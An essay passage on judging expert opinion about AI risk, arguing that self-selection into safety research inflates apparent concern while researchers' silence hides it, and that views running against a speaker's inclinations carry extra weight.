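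Most people can't evaluate all the arguments themselves, so they rely partly on what experts think. A social explanation for experts' views changes how much people can learn from the number of experts on each side.

Self-selection is probably the largest problem with counting how many safety researchers are worried. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AI risk and 100 find it convincing. Half of those 100 go into safety research, and so do 2% of the other 900. The field then has 68 members, of whom 50, or 74%, are worried. That majority exists because worried people were more likely to enter the field, and it would exist even if years of research never changed anyone's mind.

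Silence distorts the count in the other direction, making concern look less common than it is. Suppose 30% of a company's researchers think its models are dangerous, but half of them keep quiet to protect their jobs, while the other 70% all say the models are safe. Only about 18% of those who speak will sound worried.

Both distortions can affect the same company, so it isn't enough to adjust the numbers for one of them in the direction one prefers. Better evidence comes from people who had no view before they studied the question. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were close to being such people, and months of argument did not persuade them of the experts' view. That counts against the warnings, though less strongly because the superforecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress.

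Opinions that go against the speaker's inclinations also deserve extra weight. METR exists to look for dangerous behaviour in AI, so its judgement that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk is more reassuring than the same judgement from the company that built them. Gary Marcus has spent years attacking exaggerated claims about AI, so he is more persuasive than most when he says the companies building it have too much power. Ng, who has his own theory about why people become alarmed, admits that motives are hard to guess and writes that "arguments based on substantive issues ultimately carry the most weight".
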